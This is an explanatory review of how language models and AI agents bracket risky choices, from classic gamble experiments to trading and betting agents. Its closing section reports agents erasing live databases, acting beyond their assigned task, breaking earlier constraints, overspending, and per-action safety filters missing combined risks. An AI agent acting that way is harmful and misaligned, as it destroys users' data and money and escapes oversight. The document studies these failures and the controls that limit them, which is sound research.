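Given the question the models were asked, this result doesn't look like evidence that most of them bracket narrowly. In the first version, a shopper is buying a jacket for 125 dollars and a calculator for 15, and learns that another branch, five minutes' drive away, sells the calculator for 10. In the second version, the jacket costs 15 dollars and the calculator 125, or 120 at the other branch. The drive saves 5 dollars on a 140-dollar purchase in both versions, but people are more willing to make it when the calculator costs 15 dollars.

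The problem adapts another one from Tversky and Kahneman's 1981 paper, in which the drive took 20 minutes. It tests mental accounting, specifically the mistake of judging a saving against the price of one item. Bini and colleagues list it under risk preferences, but it involves no uncertainty and no separate gambles whose outcomes could be added, so a model could give the human answer and still combine gambles perfectly.

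Claude 3 Opus's result is also hard to interpret. Either it chose to drive only for the expensive calculator a hundred times in a row, or the classification counts only one of the two consistent answers as rational. Refusing both trips would be reasonable for someone who thinks saving 5 dollars isn't worth a five-minute drive.

For problems with two scenarios, the prompt also told models to treat each scenario as "completely separate from the other". This instruction is harmless in the calculator problem, where the scenarios are alternatives, but in the 1981 pair it would rule out combining the two choices, which is what the test is meant to detect.

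### Adding a sure amount to a gamble

Another problem in the same study comes closer to testing whether models combine outcomes, although Bini and colleagues used it to measure diminishing sensitivity. Kahneman and Tversky published the problem in 1979. In one scenario, the chooser receives 1,000 dollars and then picks between an even chance of gaining another 1,000 and a sure gain of 500. In the other, the chooser receives 2,000 dollars and then picks between an even chance of losing 1,000 and a sure loss of 500.

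If the chooser adds the initial payment, both scenarios offer the same choice between a sure 1,500 dollars and an even chance of 1,000 or 2,000 dollars. Most people nevertheless take the sure amount in the first and gamble in the second. Ellis and Freeman count this as a special case of narrow bracketing, in which only one of the decisions has more than one option.

GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro gave the human pattern in all 100 of their answers. Llama 3 70B took the sure amount both times in all 100 of its answers. The instruction to keep the scenarios separate doesn't explain the difference, because the outcomes to be added are within the same scenario.

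Three of the four models behaved as if they had not added the initial payment to the outcomes of each option. This is suggestive but far from proof. The options have equal expected values, so a risk-neutral model would be indifferent between them, and the words "winning" and "losing" may be enough to change its choice. The problem is also among the most famous in the field, so the models may have been repeating the published answer. The required format put the choice before a short explanation, which meant these models could not work out the totals in writing first. A current reasoning model could do so before it answers.

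### Eleven choices in one prompt

Mikaelson and colleagues tested much newer models and did vary whether choices appeared together. They presented the eleven choices between their 20-token gamble and a sure amount either all in one context or each in a separate context. Claude Opus 5's certainty equivalent differed by up to 1.46 tokens between the two formats, while those of GPT-5.6, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.6 did not change.

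Opus 5's valuation of the gamble shifts by 1.46 tokens, which is sizeable for a gamble worth 10 on average. But the eleven choices all involve the same gamble, each time against a different sure amount. A model has a total to consider only if it treats all eleven outcomes as ones it will receive. Seeing the whole list might still change its answers, for example by making it easier to identify where the sure amount passes 10.

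If the outcomes did add up, a cautious model that brackets broadly should become more willing to gamble, so its certainty equivalent should rise. This is because eleven independent gambles are much safer as a group than one alone. Mikaelson and colleagues report the size of the shift but not its direction. Opus 5 also shifted by 0.95 tokens when only the order of the two options changed, so much of the 1.46-token shift could be ordinary instability.

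The zeros are no more informative, because those three models barely responded to rewording either, and GPT-5.6 was too close to risk-neutral on this gamble for grouping to matter.

### How to run the test on a model

The experimenter first measures the model's certainty equivalent for each gamble alone, then chooses sure amounts that would lead a narrow bracketer into a dominated pair. Kimi K3, for example, valued an even chance of 20 tokens at 7.76 when choosing for a person. Suppose that it turns out to be risk-neutral about losses, which Mikaelson and colleagues did not measure. The experimenter could then offer these decisions:

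| | Safe option | Risky option |
|---|---|---|
| Decision 1 | Gain 8 tokens | Even chance of gaining 20 or nothing |
| Decision 2 | Lose 11 tokens | Even chance of losing 20 or nothing |

If Kimi K3 judged each decision alone, it would take the sure 8 tokens and then gamble on the loss. The person would then gain 8 tokens or lose 12. With the opposite answers, the person would gain 9 or lose 11, which is one token better in either case. These numbers don't appear in any textbook, and the experimenter could disguise the problem further by presenting it as a supplier's rebate and a repair bill.

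The prompt must say that the same person receives the sum of both outcomes and that the two draws are independent. The experimenter can then vary how the decisions appear:

| Presentation | What a dominated pair of answers would indicate |
|---|---|
| Each decision in its own conversation | No mistake, since the model cannot see the other decision |
| Both described at the start, answers requested in two messages | The model did not connect the decisions across messages |
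| Both in one message, totals hidden | The model had every number in front of it and did not add |
| All four pairs, totals shown | A misreading or a random error |

The two-message version should give the terms of both decisions at the start. If the model learned of decision 2 only after taking the 8 tokens, the better pair of choices would no longer be available, and gambling on the loss could be sensible. Each version should also be run with and without written reasoning, because a model that adds the outcomes only when it can write out the calculation may not add them in the middle of a long task.

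A hedge can test whether a model avoids both narrow bracketing and correlation neglect. Suppose the person will already receive 20 tokens if a coin lands heads, and the model chooses between a sure 9 tokens and 20 tokens if the same coin lands tails. The bet on tails guarantees a total of 20 tokens, while the sure 9 leaves a gamble worth about 18.2 under the utility of x^0.73 used earlier for Kimi K3. A model that adds the outcomes correctly therefore takes the bet. A narrow bracketer takes the 9 tokens because it values the bet on its own at less than 8. A model that adds the outcomes but assumes two separate coins also takes the 9 tokens, because it values the two bets together at about 17.7, less than 18.2.

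The experimenter can distinguish a narrow bracketer from a model that only neglects correlation by returning to the earlier pair of gambles on separate coins, each with a sure 8 tokens as the alternative. The narrow bracketer takes the sure amounts again, while the other model accepts both gambles.

None of this works for a model like GPT-5.6, which is nearly risk-neutral over small sums. Ellis and Freeman's shopping task suggests supplying the preferences through a payment formula instead. The prompt could say that a user will receive $100 times the square root of the total number of tokens, and ask the model to maximise the user's average payment. The model would then make two decisions, each between a sure 6 tokens and an even chance of 20 or nothing, with a separate coin flip for each gamble.

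| | Sure amount each time | Gamble each time |
|---|---|---|
| One decision alone | $245 | $224 on average |
| Both decisions together | $346 | $382 on average |

A model that applies the formula to each decision separately takes the sure amount twice, which costs the user about 35 dollars on average. A model that applies it to the combined outcome gambles twice, which also beats gambling once (377 dollars). The experimenter should first offer the single decision as a check. A model that gambles on it is probably counting tokens and ignoring the formula, so its answers to the pair would look like broad bracketing even though it never applied the formula to the total.

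## Investments and bets judged after each outcome

In the combination tests above, the chooser makes every decision before learning any result. Investors and gamblers usually see the result of one decision before making the next, so they have many chances to judge a gain or loss on its own.

### Why shares pay more than bonds

Shares in the United States have historically returned several percentage points a year more than government bonds. Shares are riskier, but a plausible aversion to risk over total wealth would justify only a small part of the gap. Economists call this the equity premium puzzle. In 1995, Benartzi and Thaler proposed that myopic loss aversion explains it, meaning that loss-averse investors who frequently check their portfolios demand a high return for holding shares.

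Suppose shares beat bonds by 6% a year on average, with a standard deviation of 20%, and returns are normally distributed and independent from one period to the next. Suppose also that an investor values gains and losses relative to bonds in proportion to their size, but gives losses λ times as much weight as gains.

| How often the investor evaluates | Chance that shares have trailed bonds | λ above which the investor prefers bonds |
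|---|---|---|
| Every trading day | 49% | 1.05 |
| Every month | 47% | 1.24 |
| Every year | 38% | 2.1 |
| Every five years | 25% | 5.5 |

Over a single day, the average gain on shares is tiny compared with their usual swings, so holding them is almost an even bet, and even slight loss aversion makes them unattractive. An investor with a loss aversion of λ = 2.25 is indifferent to holding shares when evaluating them about every 14 months, close to the one-year interval that Benartzi and Thaler estimated.

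Low values of λ in language models don't rule out myopic loss aversion. Marks and Vollberg found a λ of at least 1.07 for Kimi K2.5. A chooser with that λ would avoid shares if it judged each day's return alone.

### The nine-round lottery

Uri Gneezy and Jan Potters tested the theory in 1997 with a task that most later experiments copy. In each of nine rounds, a person receives a fixed sum and decides how much of it to stake on a lottery. The stake earns 250% with probability one-third, and otherwise the person loses it. The average gain is about 17% of the stake.

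Gneezy and Potters had one group of people choose a stake and see the result every round. Another group chose one stake for three rounds at a time, then saw the three results together. The first group staked about half their money, and the second staked about two-thirds.

For someone who stakes 100 units per round and values money linearly apart from loss aversion, the lottery looks like this:

| Rounds judged together | Chance of losing money overall | λ above which the person stakes nothing |
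|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 1.25 |
| 3 | 30% | 1.56 |
| 9 | 38% | 2.11 |

Going from one round to three changes the choice only if λ is between 1.25 and 1.56. Someone who added up all nine rounds would make the same choice in either group, so a difference between the groups suggests that some people used a narrower bracket.

The theory predicts which group will stake more, but not the amounts. Doubling the stake doubles the score for the chooser it describes, so the best stake is always everything or nothing, whereas most people choose something in between.

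### Does the effect survive realistic returns?

Few investments triple in value or become worthless in one period, so in 2017 John Beshears and colleagues ran a version of the experiment with returns of +25% or −10% and let gains and losses carry over from one round to the next. They paid participants more than $200,000 in total and found no effect. They suspected that the original result depended on the all-or-nothing lottery.

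Schwaiger, Strucks and Zeisberger (2024), in *The Consequences of Narrow Framing for Risk-Taking*, reran the experiment with 2,245 students in the Netherlands and Austria, changing one feature at a time. The last column of the table below shows how many standard deviations more the three-round group staked.

| Possible returns | Results carry over? | Rounds | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| +250% or −100% | No | 9 | 0.45 |
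| +230% or −90% | No | 9 | 0.36 |
| +25% or −10% | No | 9 | 0.27 |
| +25% or −10% | No | 30 | 0.29 |
| +25% or −10% | Yes | 9 | 0.28 |
| +25% or −10% | Yes | 30 | 0.42 |

The difference was statistically significant in all six versions, including the one in the fifth row, which uses the same returns and compounding as Beshears and colleagues' version. In the most realistic version (last row), students who decided every three rounds staked 12 percentage points more of their balance. An effect of that size is easy to miss in a smaller sample, which is probably why earlier results conflicted.

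In the standard design, the group that decides less often also sees results less often. Bellemare, Krause and colleagues (2004), in *Myopic Loss Aversion*, separated the two effects and concluded that less frequent feedback was enough to make people invest more. But Schwaiger, Strucks and Zeisberger (2025), in *Decision Flexibility, Not Information Feedback, Explains Myopic Loss Aversion*, found in two much larger studies that people took less risk mainly when they could revise their investments more often, and that the frequency of feedback mattered little.

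People seem to judge together all the rounds that a single decision covers, even if they see the results one by one. This differs from the usual explanation, which is that seeing frequent losses puts investors off. If trading agents behave the same way, a company that wants its agent to hold good investments through bad weeks should limit how often the agent can trade, which would help more than hiding daily prices from it.

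### The lottery with DeepSeek agents

*Myopic Loss Aversion (MLA) Revisited* (Wang, 2025), a master's thesis from Utrecht University, seems to be the only direct test of myopic loss aversion on language models so far. Wang gave the Gneezy and Potters task to people and to agents built on DeepSeek's language models. Both took less risk under frequent feedback, as myopic loss aversion predicts.

Wang also had people do the task with DeepSeek as an adviser. Those who accepted its advice tended to stick with what they were already doing, while those who rejected it showed the reverse of myopic loss aversion. So an adviser that calculates well may do little to correct the bias in the people it advises.

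One thesis on one model family can't establish that language models in general have this bias. DeepSeek may also have learned the expected answer in training, since Gneezy and Potters' paper has more than 1,700 citations and its lottery is easy to recognise. A stronger test would disguise the lottery, fit its payoffs to each model's measured λ, and vary decisions and feedback separately, as the 2025 studies did with people. Nobody seems to have run this test on models.

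### Reacting to the latest result

An agent may bet less after a loss because it has changed its estimate of the odds, which can make it look like a myopic investor. Horowitz and Plonsky (2025) studied this kind of learning in *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns*. GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and 110 people chose between two options 100 times. They didn't know the odds, but after each choice they saw what both options had paid.

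In one task, option A always gave 0 points. Option B gave 1 point 90% of the time and lost 10 points otherwise, for an average loss of 0.1 points. The models chose B in 74% to 90% of rounds, depending on the model and on how the prompt presented past results, and people chose it in 71%. When B lost 10 points, the models mostly avoided it in the next round but went back to it the round after.

Choosing whichever option gave more last time reproduces most of this behaviour. The models' choices matched this rule 78% to 91% of the time on average, compared with 67% for people. In another task, one option gave 9 points on one side of a coin and the other gave 6 points on the opposite side. When the history was spread over a chat, both models followed the rule in every round, so they chose the better option only about half the time. Over 100 rounds they would earn about 375 points, compared with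 450 for always choosing the better option.

Repeating the whole history in every prompt helped Gemini in some tasks, but the preference for recent results remained. The models had to answer with a single letter, so they couldn't work out averages in writing. Both are also small models from 2024, and a current reasoning model might calculate which option had paid more so far.

Reacting to the latest result is different from narrow bracketing. A narrow bracketer who knows the odds has no reason to treat a bet differently because it lost last time. A model that reacts to the latest result could combine several bets correctly and still choose badly, because its estimate of each bet is poor.

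### Selling winners and keeping losers

Many investors sell shares that have gained value and keep those that have lost it, a habit called the disposition effect. Narrow bracketing could contribute to it. Someone who treats each share as a separate account and measures gains and losses from its purchase price may sell a winning share to secure the gain, or keep a losing one in the hope of breaking even. An investor who considered only the future value of the whole portfolio would ignore the purchase price, except for its effect on taxes.

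Yee and Koh (2026), in *Large Language Models as Calibrated Measurement Instruments for Behavioral Parameters*, gave four models prompts that described them as analytical investors who decide by expected value. They reported a disposition effect of 0.06, against a human benchmark of 1.60, and a loss-aversion coefficient (λ) of 1.12. Because the prompts specified how to decide, these figures don't show how the models behave by default. When the prompt described an investor who finds losses especially painful, λ rose to 3.00.

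The disposition figures are also hard to compare. The human benchmark looks like the rate at which people sell winners divided by the rate at which they sell losers. If so, 1 means no effect and 0.06 means a strong preference for selling losers. Yee and Koh treat 0.06 as almost no effect, which would make sense if it were the difference between the two rates, but such a difference cannot reach 1.60.

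Hashimoto, Takayanagi and colleagues (2025), in *Agent-Based Simulation of a Financial Market with Large Language Models*, found what looks like a strong disposition effect. They told a model that it held ten shares bought at 300 each, and varied the current price and the highest or lowest price so far. Each model made 100 decisions in each situation. These are the numbers of times it chose to sell:

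| Situation | GPT-4o | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Gain, price at its highest ever | 97 | 86 |
| Gain, price below an earlier peak | 85 | 87 |
| Loss, price at its lowest ever | 10 | 7 |
| Loss, price recovering from an earlier low | 13 | 20 |

GPT-4o sold somewhat less often when the price had fallen from a peak but was still above the purchase price. Hashimoto and colleagues interpret this as loss aversion with a shifting reference point, since the same price is a loss when compared with the peak. Qwen showed no such change after gains.

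Loss aversion may explain these choices, but the setup of the task may have shaped them too. The prompt asked the model to keep its portfolio balanced, and an investor who keeps a constant share of wealth in stocks must sell after a rise and buy after a fall. That investor is bracketing broadly. The model also had to choose between buying and selling, so it couldn't hold a losing share, which is half of the disposition effect. The prompt also asked it to explain its emotions, which may have encouraged it to act like a nervous human investor.

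In *Dissecting AI Trading*, Ouyang and Sui (2026) reported a pronounced disposition effect in simulated markets with fourteen leading models. The model traders kept notes from round to round, unlike Yee and Koh's, and were told to maximise their earnings. But a share in this market had a constant underlying value of 14 units, given its dividends and the interest on cash. A trader who bought at 10 and sold at 18 might have sold because of the gain or because the share was now overpriced.

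Model traders in another simulation seem to have paid attention to underlying value. In *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025), prices typically settled near that value, whereas human traders in the same kind of market tend to produce bubbles and crashes. An experimenter could separate value trading from the disposition effect by giving two copies of a model the same portfolio at the same market price, then telling one that it had bought below that price and the other that it had bought above it. Only the purchase price could then explain a difference in how often they sell.

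### Slot machines and the freedom to bet again

In *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?* (Lee, Shin and colleagues, 2025), six models played a slot machine. Each bet had a 30% chance of paying back three times the stake and otherwise paid nothing, so the player lost 10% of the stake on average. The models started with $100 and could stop at any time.

When every bet was 10 dollars, no model went bankrupt in more than 3.1% of games. When the models could bet between 5 and 100 dollars, the bankruptcy rates ranged from 5% to 72%. They also bet a larger share of their remaining money after a loss. To find out which part of this freedom mattered, Lee and colleagues added one element at a time for Llama 3.1 8B:

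| How the stake is set | Games ending in bankruptcy |
|---|---|
| Always 70 dollars | 2% |
| Model chooses once, up to 70 dollars | 5% |
| Model chooses every round, up to 70 dollars | 85% |
| Model chooses every round, up to 100 dollars | 80% |

The chance to choose again accounted for nearly all of the gap. Part of this effect may be mechanical, since someone who loses 70 of 100 dollars has too little left for another 70-dollar bet. Three larger models (GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash) also went bankrupt more often when they could vary their bets below a fixed maximum than when they had to bet the maximum every time, although the increase depended on the maximum.

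People in the Gneezy and Potters task also did worse when they could choose more often, but this was because they staked too little on a favourable lottery, whereas Llama kept betting on an unfavourable one.

Including past losses in the bracket can cause loss chasing that a narrower bracket would prevent. A player with Tversky and Kahneman's median parameters would refuse a 25-dollar bet on this machine if they judged it alone, because it scores about −12. If the player has already lost 50 dollars and adds that loss to the bet, stopping scores about −70 and betting about −59, so the player accepts. Betting scores higher because it offers a 30% chance to break even and each further dollar of loss hurts less. Narrow bracketing therefore does not explain why a player would raise the stake after a loss.

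In this game, it is best to consider all the remaining rounds together. The expected loss grows with more play, so a player who wants money should stop at once. Some of the models' persistence may have come from the instructions in their prompts. In a related investment game, asking the models to set their own profit goals roughly doubled the bankruptcy rate, from about 19% to 36%, and the models often raised their goals as they played.

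### A season of football bets

Choosing a good stake also requires an estimate of the odds. In *KellyBench*, Grady, Parker and colleagues (2026) asked five leading models to grow a bankroll over the 2023–24 English Premier League season. The models received historical data, built their own forecasting programs and bet at real bookmakers' odds. They had to place at least one bet on each matchday, but it could be as small as a penny.

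The Kelly criterion gives the share of wealth to bet for the fastest long-run growth. If a bet wins r pounds for every pound staked, with probability p, that share is

f = (rp − (1 − p)) / r

Under the Kelly formula, a bettor with a 55% chance of winning an even-money bet should stake 10% of their wealth. If the formula gives zero or less, they should not bet.

All five models lost money on average over five attempts each, from 8% for GPT-5.4 to 90% for Kimi K2.5. Three of the 25 attempts made a profit, and six ended in bankruptcy. The models lost money mainly because their probabilities were less accurate than those implied by the bookmakers' odds, so they wrongly judged many bets to be favourable.

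Poor execution made the losses worse. Nearly every model discussed Kelly betting, but in seven attempts the model wrote code for it and never used it to place bets. Kimi K2.5 wrote a correct function, failed to call it, and accidentally staked 98% of its remaining money on a single match. Cautious betting could be well reasoned. In one attempt, GPT-5.4 worked out that it had no advantage over the bookmakers, so it placed penny bets for the rest of the season.

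None of this is clear evidence of narrow bracketing. A bettor who wants to maximise average log wealth can apply the Kelly formula to each bet in turn without considering the whole season, because logarithms turn compounding into addition. But simultaneous bets share one bankroll, so the bettor has to consider them together. Five stakes of 25% each, for example, would exceed the bankroll. An experimenter could test for narrow bracketing by offering a model several favourable matches with known odds, first on separate days and then all on one day, and checking whether it stakes less on each match when they share a day.

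### What trading records reveal

*What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) covers agents trading with real money, including 3,505 accounts that traded highly volatile cryptocurrencies for three weeks. About 43% of positions gained at least 3% at some point within a day, but the agents closed 49% of those at a loss. A mechanical rule for closing positions would have improved the average result by 0.39 percentage points.

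This is the reverse of selling winners too early. It is also weak evidence about bracketing, because volatile prices often rise 3% by chance and a trader cannot predict when a rise will end. An agent that evaluated its whole portfolio perfectly could have the same record.

Measures of portfolio risk are more useful than returns for telling whether a model judges its investments as a portfolio, but they don't show why its risk was low. *StockBench* (2025) compared models with an investor who held the same kind of shares for four months. The investor's portfolio fell by up to 15.2% from its peak. Every model's largest fall was smaller, and the best models' were between about 11% and 14%. The models may have diversified well, or they may have avoided one share after another because each looked risky. Just keeping a fifth of the money in cash would have reduced the investor's largest fall to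 about 12%.

Records of an agent's holdings could help separate these possibilities. *From Knowing to Doing* (2026) tracks how concentrated each portfolio is, how much cash it contains and how often the agent places no orders. A large cash balance would suggest caution, though an agent could also hold cash because it expects prices to fall. The format of the decisions matters too. *LiveTradeBench* (2025) requires the model to divide its money among all the assets at every step, which already groups the risks. An agent asked separately whether to buy or sell each stock would have to group them itself.

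### Separating the explanations

Some of an agent's apparent inconsistency across a series of bets may be random variation. *TrustTrade* (2026) describes trading agents built on GPT-4o mini that often made different decisions in the same market conditions. Before interpreting a cautious or erratic series of bets, an experimenter should repeat one decision many times with an identical prompt to measure this variation.

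Three further changes would then help identify the cause. The table applies to a favourable bet with stated odds, and to a chooser cautious enough to stake less when it considers each round alone than when it considers several together.

| Change to the experiment | Narrow bracketing | Reaction to recent outcomes | Miscalculation |
|---|---|---|---|
| One decision covers three rounds | Stakes more | No change on the first decision | No consistent change |
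| Last result differs, but odds and current balance are the same | No change | Stake changes | No consistent change |
| A tested program calculates each bet's odds and average return | No change | Little change | Fewer errors |

A recent loss usually leaves the agent with less money, which can be a good reason to bet less. For the second change, the experimenter should therefore write two histories that end with the same balance, one with a win last and the other with a loss last.

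The program in the third change should report on one bet at a time. If it also showed the distribution of total results, the agent would not have to calculate it, and an improvement could mean that the agent had been either bracketing narrowly or calculating badly.

The first decision of a series is especially useful because the agent has not yet seen any outcomes. If the agent stakes more on that decision when it must commit for three rounds, it cannot be reacting to recent results.

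## Small risks that add up over an agent's actions

An investor who judges each day's return alone may turn down a good investment. An agent that judges each action alone can make the opposite mistake and take too much risk. Suppose it accepts any action with less than a 1% chance of serious harm, and takes 200 actions at 0.5% each. If the risks are independent, the chance of getting through all 200 without harm is 0.995^200, or about 37%, so the chance of at least one harm is about 63%. For n actions with the same chance p, it is

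1 − (1 − p)^n

To keep the total risk at 5% over 200 actions, the agent must limit the risk of each action to p = 1 − 0.95^(1/200), which is about 0.026%, or one in 3,900. The 1% rule allows nearly 40 times that much risk per action.

A per-action limit also depends on what counts as one action. The same agent would refuse to run a script that makes all 200 changes at once, because the script has a 63% chance of doing harm, but would make the changes one by one. *The Irreversibility Budget* (2026) tested this weakness by splitting $1.5 million into transfers below a per-action cap. The cap let the full amount through, while a ledger that tracked total exposure let through only $459,000.

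### When the total should change the choice

A 63% chance of at least one harm over 200 actions can be worth accepting. If each action saves the user 10 dollars and has a 0.5% chance of causing a harm that costs 1,000 dollars, it is worth 5 dollars on average, and 200 actions are worth 1,000 dollars. A risk-neutral agent accepts them, and it is right to do so if the user cares only about the average total.

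Whether an agent judges actions one at a time or together matters when the cost of one failure depends on how many others occur. Suppose the user has two copies of a database, and each failure destroys one. The first failure costs nothing, the second costs 10,000 dollars, and later ones add nothing. Each of the 200 actions again saves 10 dollars and has a 0.5% chance of failure. No single action can destroy both copies, so an agent that judges each action alone accepts all 200. But the chance of two or more failures is about 26%, so the expected loss is about 2,640 dollars, more than the 2,000 dollars saved. An agent can therefore take too much risk even if it calculates the expected value of each action correctly.

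Narrow bracketing can make the agent too cautious when only the first failure does damage. Suppose the first failure costs the user 2,500 dollars and later ones cost nothing. One action alone loses 2.50 dollars on average, but all 200 together gain about 417 dollars on average, because the user can lose the 2,500 dollars only once. Narrow bracketing leads to too much risk mainly when the agent treats small chances as zero, when the user can absorb only a few failures, or when the user has set a limit on the total.

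### Dependence and the chance to undo

Suppose each of the 200 actions has a 0.5% chance of causing harm. If they either all fail or all succeed, the chance of any harm in a run is 0.5%. If no two can fail in the same run, the chance is 200 × 0.5% = 100%. The average number of harms per run is one in both cases.

The total risk can't exceed the sum of the risks of the separate actions, however those risks are linked. Allowing each of 200 actions a risk of 5%/200 = 0.025% therefore keeps the total within 5%. *CENTRY* (2026) divides an allowed failure probability evenly over future steps in this way, but notes that an even split can be inefficient. An even split gives a harmless file search the same allowance as a deletion.

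Actions within one job often share a cause of failure. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) measured how often coding agents do things outside the task they were given. Claude Code did this in 0.0% of runs when it had a statement of what the user had authorised, and in 17.1% of runs on matched tasks without one. Leaving out the statement raises the risk of every action in the job.

A more general formula allows for any dependence. Let h₁ be the chance of harm on the first action, h₂ the chance on the second if the first did no harm, and so on. The chance of at least one harm is then

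1 − (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂)…(1 − hₙ)

In *A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents*, Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) show that an agent will almost surely break a safety rule eventually unless its risk per step falls fast enough. Any fixed risk per step, however small, eventually leads to a violation. If the risk at step k is 1/k from the second step on, the chance of staying safe still falls to zero. If it is 1/k² from the second step on, the agent has a 50% chance of staying safe forever. In their experiments, GPT-5.5 broke a constraint set many turns earlier 11.5% of the time, although nobody was trying to mislead it.

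Being able to undo actions can help as much as being more careful. If a backup can reverse 95% of failures, the chance of permanent harm falls from 0.5% to 0.025% per action, and from 63% to 4.9% over 200 actions. But the backup gives little protection if the agent can delete it along with the data.

Some agents take reversibility into account. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) tested 13 agents on tasks where a tool showed only some of the relevant records. In one version, three agents went ahead 29 to 38 percentage points more often when they could undo the action.

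### Three totals an agent may need to track

| What adds up | How it adds up | What the agent needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| Chances of irreversible damage | Nearly a plain sum while the total is small, if independent | An estimate of the risk of each action |
| Spending against a budget | An exact sum | The amount spent and the likely cost of finishing |
| Errors that later steps build on | One error can cause others | Whether its earlier work is correct |

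#### Irreversible damage

*Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on ordinary accidents. It covers reports of agent incidents from January 2025 to October 2026. Of the 72 incidents that caused real-world harm and met the paper's criteria, 62 involved no attacker. Data loss was the most common harm, with 32 cases.

They then rebuilt 96 incidents offline, most with a control version that lacked only the suspected cause. In one, an agent fixes a bug in a demo application whose test suite shares a database with the live site. Running the tests to check the fix erases 1,206 live records. Current models erased the records in about half of the sessions, but in none of the 15 control sessions, where the tests used a temporary database.

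Across the 48 replications with no attacker, five models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, caused harm in 20% to 31% of sessions with the hazard and at most 1% of sessions without it. The newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 caused harm in 12% of sessions on the 63 replications it completed, some of which had attackers, compared with 15% to 35% for the other five models.

In many of these accidents the agents seem not to have noticed the risk, so the accidents don't show that agents accept small risks without adding them up. When Wang, Alam and colleagues followed each tool output with a warning that named the hazard and its consequence, Sonnet 4.6's harm rate fell to 2%. With a note of the same length that did not mention the hazard, the models' rates stayed between 83% and 98%. An agent that assumes running a test suite carries no risk will count it as zero even if it considers all its actions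 together.

The contrast with the controls also suggests that a few environments carry most of the risk. An agent may take two hundred actions in a safe copy of a database and add almost no risk, while its first test run on a shared database can destroy that database. The formula for independent risks therefore suits many separate jobs better than many actions within one job.

Other records show how serious accidents can be. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026) examined 547 incidents that users of coding agents had reported on GitHub, a site where developers share software. Nearly 60% were of high or critical severity, and 170 involved data loss. Nobody counted the sessions in which nothing went wrong, so these figures can't give a risk per action.

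#### Spending

An agent can add up its spending more easily than its risks, because it can know the cost of each step, but it can still overspend through many small charges. *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill* (Churchill, 2026) recounts a case from a report by Google Cloud and the security firm Mandiant. An accounting agent kept trying to fix a corrupted record and made more than 15,000 paid requests in under an hour. The bill was about $50,000, or roughly $3.30 per request, so a spending limit on single requests would probably not have stopped the agent.

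The agent may have ignored the total, or it may have been too optimistic that the next attempt would work. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) often found such over-optimism in *BAGEN*. They let five models complete tasks without a spending limit, then replayed each partial run and asked the same model how much more it would need to finish. The model could give a range or declare the task impossible. The tasks included puzzles, web searches, software repairs and warehouse management.

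In all 20 combinations of model and task type, the models underestimated the budget they still needed more often than they overestimated it. On software repairs that succeeded, the true figure fell within Claude Opus 4.7's estimated range 30% of the time and within GPT-5.2 Instant's 44% of the time. On runs that failed, the models still judged success possible more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget. Stopping when the model declared a task impossible would have cut the text generated on failed runs by 28% to 64%, but it would also have lowered the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points.

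Agents don't always keep to a stated budget. In *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026), the small model Qwen3.5 9B stayed within its limit on generated text in fewer than half of its attempts. Training with feedback on the remaining budget helped, but no method produced perfect compliance.

Showing the agent a running total can help without any training. *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (2025) gave agents limits of 10, 30 or 50 tool calls on customer-service tasks. With a budget tracker and a limit of 10, an agent solved 27.2% of tasks on all four attempts, more than an agent with a limit of 50 and no tracker. This is the closest published comparison to showing or hiding the risk already taken, but it tracks tool calls, which the agent can count exactly.

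#### Errors that later steps build on

If each step has a 1% chance of a fatal error and nobody corrects the errors, the chance of success falls below half after 69 steps. Over 200 steps, the chance of failure is about 87%. If the agent catches nine in ten errors before they do damage, the chance of failure falls to about 18%, so recovery can matter more than the error rate.

In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) traced errors through 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems, using a language model to annotate the runs. The median error that led to failure occurred 18% of the way through the run. In 72% of runs, something contradicted the error before the final failure, but in 88% of those, no agent acted on the contradiction. Restoring the agents' earlier state would have been enough in only 35 of the 95 runs. In 56, the fault was in a plan or policy that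 the agents would have followed again.

All 95 runs had failed, so these figures don't measure how often agents catch an early error and go on to succeed. Still, they show that going back a few steps may not remove the cause of a failure.

An agent's errors also lead to more errors. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) classified 6,967 mistakes. The largest group was mistakes in carrying out actions, and only 35% of these were original faults. The rest followed from earlier mistakes. Someone who treated every mistake as independent would overestimate the number of separate risks and underestimate how much damage one early mistake can do.

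### Scoring single actions or whole runs

Most safety filters in commercial use check each tool call separately, according to *AgentTrust* (2026). *SafetyDrift* (2026) gives an example of what such a filter can miss. An agent reads an internal document that contains passwords, then sends an email. Each action is acceptable alone, but together they can leak the passwords. Adding up the risks of the separate actions would not reveal the problem either, because the email is dangerous as a result of the agent having read the document.

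Scoring only the end of a run also misses risk. An agent can delete files without a backup, happen to delete the right ones, and receive full marks. *ToolChain-CRC* (2026) proves that controlling errors in final answers doesn't control failures along the way, unless the answer's score also captures those failures.

Some designs give the agent an explicit risk budget. In *Spawn Freely, Act Sparingly* (2026), software outside the model assigns each proposed action a risk allowance before the action is taken, and the allowances can't add up to more than the permitted chance of catastrophe. This works even if the number of actions has no fixed limit, because later allowances can keep shrinking. *G-CARB* (Yu, Partovi Nia and colleagues, 2026) instead keeps a running total of harm and uses past runs to calibrate when to stop the agent. Its guarantee covers the average harm across runs, so a single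 run can still exceed the budget.

Waiting for losses to appear before stopping agents can be too slow. In *The Irreversibility Budget*, a rule stopped a group of agents once losses reached a limit, but losses rose to 2.2 times that limit when they were reported late. TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* reports an alleged accident with Claude Code in which a person would have had less than two minutes to step in.

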